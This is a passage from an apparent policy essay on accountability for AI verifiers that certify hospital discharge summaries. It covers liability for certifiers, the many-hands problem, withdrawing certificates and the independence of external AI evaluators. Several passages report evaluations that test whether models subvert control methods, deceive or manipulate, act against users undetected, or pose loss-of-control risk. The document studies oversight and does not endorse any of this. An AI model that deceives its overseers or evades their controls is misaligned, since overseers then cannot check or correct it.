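Complaints therefore give a distorted picture of a verifier's mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 summaries, the judge stopped 98 good ones and passed 40 faulty ones. Suppose half of the doctors whose good summaries it stopped complain, but only one in ten of the patients whose faulty summaries it passed discovers the error. The quality office then receives 49 complaints that the judge is too strict and 4 that it is too lenient. If the office makes the judge more lenient to reduce complaints, the judge will pass more faulty summaries, which is the more dangerous error.

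Public certificates partly avoid this problem because anyone can challenge them. Thomas Bloom could correct the claim about Erdős problem 124 within a day because the proof and its statement were public. A hospital can't publish discharge summaries, so it has to give the few people who may see them the same chance to raise a challenge.

The patient is the most obvious of these people. Before she went home, a nurse could have given her the medication list, told her that an AI system had checked it, and named a pharmacist to call if anything looked wrong. She or her daughter might have remembered that a doctor had halved the dose. This would have taken little effort and could have prevented the bleeding, whereas a right to an explanation would have helped only afterwards. But it works only if the patient is well enough to read the list and knows what she was taking. An 82-year-old leaving hospital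 may not manage this, so her daughter and her family doctor should have the same opportunity.

Patients can't contest errors they can't notice, so the hospital needs someone to contest certificates on their behalf. A pharmacist could regularly examine summaries that the judge has passed, concentrating on those where a doctor changed a high-risk drug. The pharmacist should have access to the full chart and the power to withdraw a certificate. The pharmacist should not report to the office that approved the judge, because that would repeat Adelphi's mistake of letting people review their own decisions.

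News of a successful challenge also has to reach everyone who relied on the certificate. The hospital should record who it sent each summary to, so that it can warn them if it withdraws the summary. If it corrected only its own copy, the family doctor would keep prescribing 5 mg.

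## Who answers for a wrong certificate

Correcting the summary and warning the family doctor would protect the patient taking apixaban from another bleed. But her daughter could still be waiting for someone to explain why the hospital certified the wrong dose and to face consequences if the explanation is poor.

### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum to which the actor must answer. Under this widely used definition, openness alone isn't accountability. If the hospital put its audit trail on a website, anyone could read it, but nobody would have to answer questions about it.

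The daughter could turn to several forums. Their powers differ between countries, but they typically reach different people.

| Forum | Whom it can question | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Court | The hospital, its suppliers, the doctor | Compensation |
| Medical regulator | The doctor | Limits on the right to practise |
| Health inspectorate | The hospital | Orders to change procedures |
| Hospital board | The hospital's own staff | Discipline or dismissal |
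| Journalists | Anyone willing to reply | Bad publicity |

Her choice could affect who is blamed. A medical regulator would examine the doctor who released the summary one minute after opening it. It would usually have no power over the technicians who maintained the search index, so its inquiry might end with a reprimand for the doctor while the index stayed out of date.

### Many hands

Suppose the vendor had built its judge on another company's language model, and a certification firm had certified the judge for checking discharge summaries. Five parties would then have contributed to the false certificate.

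| Party | Its defence | Evidence it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model correctly read the chart entries it received | Weights, training records |
| Judge vendor | The hospital's software chose those entries | Settings of the judge, records of calls |
| Hospital | A certified judge passed the summary | Chart, search index, approvals |
| Ward doctor | The certificate covered every statement in the summary | Personal recollection |
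| Certification firm | It tested the judge on complete charts and never saw the hospital's index | Test results |

All five defences are true. The maker of the drafting system, which wrote the wrong dose, could add that the hospital bought the judge to catch such mistakes.

Helen Nissenbaum described this problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harm, there may be no single person who both caused it and was clearly at fault. Nissenbaum's main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Software errors, missing hardware safeguards and inadequate testing all contributed, and different people were responsible for each. Nissenbaum warned against concluding that nobody was accountable. The article names three other obstacles to accountability: people accept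 bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. The last two would apply to a hospital that says "the AI missed it" and a vendor whose licence excludes liability for harm to patients.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with many hands inside one organisation. It can hold the whole organisation to account, which spares the daughter from finding out who did what but may let the individuals stay silent. It can hold the chief executive responsible for what everyone did, even for an index he or she didn't know about. It can hold every member responsible for the whole, which would be unfair to a nurse who never used the judge. Or it can ask each person to answer for their own contribution. The last is the fairest, but it requires the forum to know what each person did.

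The hospital's file supplies much of that knowledge, including the date of the outdated index and the waiver by which the head of quality postponed the test on changed medication orders. Those two facts place most of the responsibility on the hospital. Without them, each of the five parties could plausibly blame another, so part of the many-hands problem is a lack of evidence.

The party that owes an explanation often doesn't have this evidence. Piernot and Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (IAPP, November 2026) that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation bore a duty, but that reconstructing the decision is harder. Companies that connect their own systems to an AI service often log only inputs and outputs, not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or the later processing. In the apixaban case, such a log might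 contain the draft summary and the word "pass". The hospital would have to explain the verdict to the daughter without knowing which chart entries the judge had received.

A court can sometimes shift this burden. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product is defective if the manufacturer doesn't. This gives the AI judge's vendor a reason to keep good records. The directive helps less with the outdated index, because it covers manufacturers and others who supply products, and a claim against the hospital would usually depend on national rules on negligence or medical liability.

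### What courts asked of a certifier

Injured people often look to the certifier when the manufacturer cannot pay. In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). French authorities discovered in 2010 that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Schmitt had her implants removed in 2012. PIP had gone bankrupt, and she sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000.

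TÜV Rheinland was PIP's *notified body*, a private organisation that an EU country authorises to assess products before they go on sale. It certified PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times over about ten years, always with advance notice. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

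In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its supervisory duties. The court also held that the purpose of notified bodies' work is to protect the people who use the devices. Whether those people can claim compensation, it held, is a matter for national law.

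National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower court had found no warning signs that would have obliged TÜV Rheinland to investigate further. In 2018, France's Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in 2021 appeal courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found the firm negligent. Litigation continued for years afterwards.

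By analogy, the firm that certified the hospital's judge would have to act if three hospitals reported that the judge had passed outdated doses, even if it suspected the hospitals' own software was to blame. It could ask for the saved chart entries, test the judge with an outdated search index, and restrict the certificate to hospitals that check how old their index is. It would not have to inspect every hospital's index. The analogy is limited because the 2017 ruling interpreted the medical device rules of the time, and many LLM judges are not medical devices.

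The ruling also gives certifiers a reason to look at very little, because a certifier that finds few warning signs will rarely have a duty to look further. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 partly corrects this for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. The equivalent for an LLM judge would be for the certifier to send summaries with planted errors through the hospital's live system without warning. Planting an old dose beside a new order would have exposed the apixaban fault.

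### The terms of independence

A manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, so the body has a commercial reason not to be too strict. AI companies and their outside evaluators have recently been negotiating over the same conflict of interest. These evaluators examine a company's models and safety practices rather than individual verdicts, but anyone who certifies a verifier has to settle similar terms.

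Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Their access excludes, among other things, customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic considers architecture unusually risky to leak and seldom relevant to a risk assessment, though it can approve exceptions. To prevent leaks, the six work separately from the rest of METR.

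Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing. It can demand redactions in categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may state publicly how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators are at earlier stages, with less access and narrower rights. At the lowest of its three levels, Anthropic selects the information, and evaluators need its approval to publish.

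OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each working within an agreed scope. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous behaviour, while Goodfire and Transluce develop tools for understanding models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

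| Term | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to internal risk staff, with listed exceptions | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Veto over publication | None | None, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |
| Disclosure of limits | METR may describe its access | Apollo Research may describe its conditions and limits |
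| Who chose the evaluators | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's terms are weaker than its chief executive had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that on 12 September Sam Altman had pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same criticism from safety researchers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, reports Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which could leave the assessors unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. This problem is public because Apollo Research had negotiated the right to disclose it.

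Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over publication because they worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. They also worried that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, and one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. But judging a model's risks can require information that a company considers a trade secret.

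### Conclusions without their evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader right than the set categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could have helped other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

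A reader of that report learns what METR concluded and that much of the support is missing, but can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. A reader of a Lean proof is much better placed to check its conclusion. A company with real secrets can't publish everything, but it could give the full file to a second evaluator or a public authority. EU law requires something similar when trade secrets stand in the way of explaining an automated decision.

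A review can be critical even when the company has the right to redact it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An October review, which 春夏冬 summarises, is also critical, attributing the low risk mainly to the limits of the models' abilities rather than to safeguards or training. Anthropic had the right to block or redact that review and did neither. This is encouraging, but a contract also has to work when the company does not want to publish.

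### Who pays, and who checks the checker

Part of Anthropic's definition of independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. The company thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, but neither exists yet.

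An auditor can depend on a company for more than payment. METR needs access to Anthropic's systems, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. These objections don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its public disagreement over the warning threshold is evidence of some independence. But METR can only ask questions and publish its judgement. It can't fine Anthropic or stop it from using a model, so any serious consequences have to come from another forum, in Bovens's terms.

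In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight or accountability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because the companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor therefore has no specification to check against, whereas in the hospital anyone can compare a dose with an order.

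Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone can't disqualify an evaluator. But US law forbids accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms' work and can punish them. AI evaluators have no equivalent supervisor. Comparing several evaluators' reports on the same company can reveal some weaknesses, but the company may have chosen all the evaluators.

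### An accord and a roadmap

Governments could set common terms. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

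Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates the signatories have since agreed on. By 31 December each company should form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing the audits. The order is also odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it writes the standards for the controls the auditor will assess.

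Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and an evaluator might review controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work. The objection still holds, since the companies and their critics already disagree about whether particular evaluators are independent.

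The UK government addressed qualifications a year earlier. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies that offer AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. These companies contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024, but independent third-party firms made up only a small part of the market. The government planned to bring together organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying individual professionals. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

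The UK plan would help a buyer find a competent evaluator and the accord commits companies to hire one, but neither does both. Nor does either give the public a right to see the evaluator's evidence, or a patient a way to claim compensation if the evaluator was careless.

### Withdrawing certificates

Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a certifier, called a notified body, must suspend, restrict or withdraw a high-risk AI system's certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The notified body must act proportionately and give reasons for its decision. Certificates are valid for at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. This article has limited reach because the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems without a notified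 body.

Nikon's Z6III camera could digitally sign each photograph so that others could verify where the image came from. In September 2025, a user showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a valid signature for an image the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked all the digital certificates it had issued for it, including those of honest photographers.

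A hospital should be able to withdraw certificates more selectively. Suppose its judge passes 9,742 of 10,000 summaries in a year, and an investigation finds that the search index failed to update for nine days. A medication order could have been missing from the judge's evidence if

*time of last index update* < *time of order* < *time of certificate*.

The number of certificates the hospital has to suspect depends on what it recorded. The second figure in the table assumes a steady flow of summaries, and the last figure is invented.

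| Information kept with each certificate | Certificates under suspicion |
|---|---|
| Only that the summary passed | 9,742 |
| The date of the certificate as well | About 240 |
| The date, the index update and the times of the patient's orders | 30 |

A pharmacist could check 30 summaries in a day, starting with those for patients who take high-risk drugs. The other 210 would need to be checked later, because the judge might also have missed new laboratory results.

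A fault in the judge requires different information. If the vendor discovered that version 3.2 sometimes overlooks the second of two orders for the same drug, the hospital would have to find every certificate that version had issued after receiving two such orders. It could do this only if it had stored the version and the chart entries. Owners of Lean proofs likewise needed to know which version of the kernel had checked each proof.

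The hospital should suspend suspect certificates while the pharmacist checks them, and withdraw those that are false. A notice should name the affected statement and ask the recipient to correct any prescription based on it. A family doctor who reads only that "certificate 5,117 is invalid" may not look at the apixaban dose.

### Requirements for a certification system

Seven requirements follow from these cases and from the earlier rules on records and appeals.

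| Requirement | Source | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products | Enough time and authority to refuse |
| Scope stated on the certificate | Desai's proposal that reports state their scope and limits | A less impressive certificate |
| Evidence an outsider can use | The PCAOB's rules on audit files; Piernot's analysis | Protection of personal data and trade secrets |
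| An independent appeal | The ruling against Adelphi University; Article 44 | A second qualified reviewer |
| Error reporting | The *Schmitt* ruling on warning signs | Staff time and legal exposure |
| Withdrawal | Article 44; the Nikon case | Records of versions and recipients |
| A remedy | The Product Liability Directive; the implant cases | Insurance, which raises prices |

Naming a decision-maker can make that person a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The ward doctor could easily become one. If a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing 10,000 summaries a year takes about 830 hours, roughly half of a full-time job. A hospital that doesn't provide those hours should not treat the doctor's click as a decision. The certificate should also name whoever approved the judge for use, since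 that person could have insisted on the postponed test.

A vendor may respond to the second requirement by choosing a scope so narrow that the claim can hardly be wrong. "Tested on complete charts" would be accurate but nearly useless to a hospital whose software selects only 14 entries. A regulator or a group of hospitals could set a minimum scope that includes the selection software. Even then, many family doctors won't read the exclusions, so the most important one should appear in the same sentence as the claim.

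Keeping evidence takes little storage. If each of the 14 chart entries has 2,000 characters, 10,000 summaries take up about 280 megabytes. Privacy and trade secrets are stronger objections, and METR's report shows how much information readers can lose when the company under review decides what to redact. Giving an independent reviewer access to everything is a reasonable compromise, but the public must then trust the reviewer.

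Small hospitals may not have a second expert who is independent of the first. They could share an appeals panel, though decisions would be slower. The panel would also see complaints from several hospitals, so it could notice a pattern in what each hospital had dismissed as a single mistake.

Accountability conflicts most directly with error reporting, because staff who expect a report to become evidence against them may keep quiet. US aviation has partly solved this problem by usually sparing pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA. A hospital could similarly protect staff who report a false certificate, while still requiring the organisation to explain itself. The certifier needs these reports too. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certified companies to record complaints about a product's compliance and make them available to the certifier,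 which makes it harder for a certifier to claim that it saw no warning signs.

Frequent withdrawals could alarm patients and lead doctors to ignore the notices. A certifier may also hesitate to withdraw a certificate because doing so looks like admitting a mistake. A rule that automatically suspends certificates whenever a defined fault appears would remove some of the certifier's discretion, but it would also suspend many correct certificates.

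The objection to compensation is that it could ruin certifiers or make them refuse difficult work. Without insurance, a firm that charges €20,000 to certify a judge can't cover injuries at every hospital that uses the judge. The AI Act generally requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, and a contract could limit how much the hospital may recover from the certifier. Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for producers of consumer software, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove that the producer was careless. A similar rule for hospitals would let the apixaban patient claim from the hospital alone. The hospital would then have to recover what it could from the vendor and the certification firm, so it would have good reason to keep records of what each of them did.
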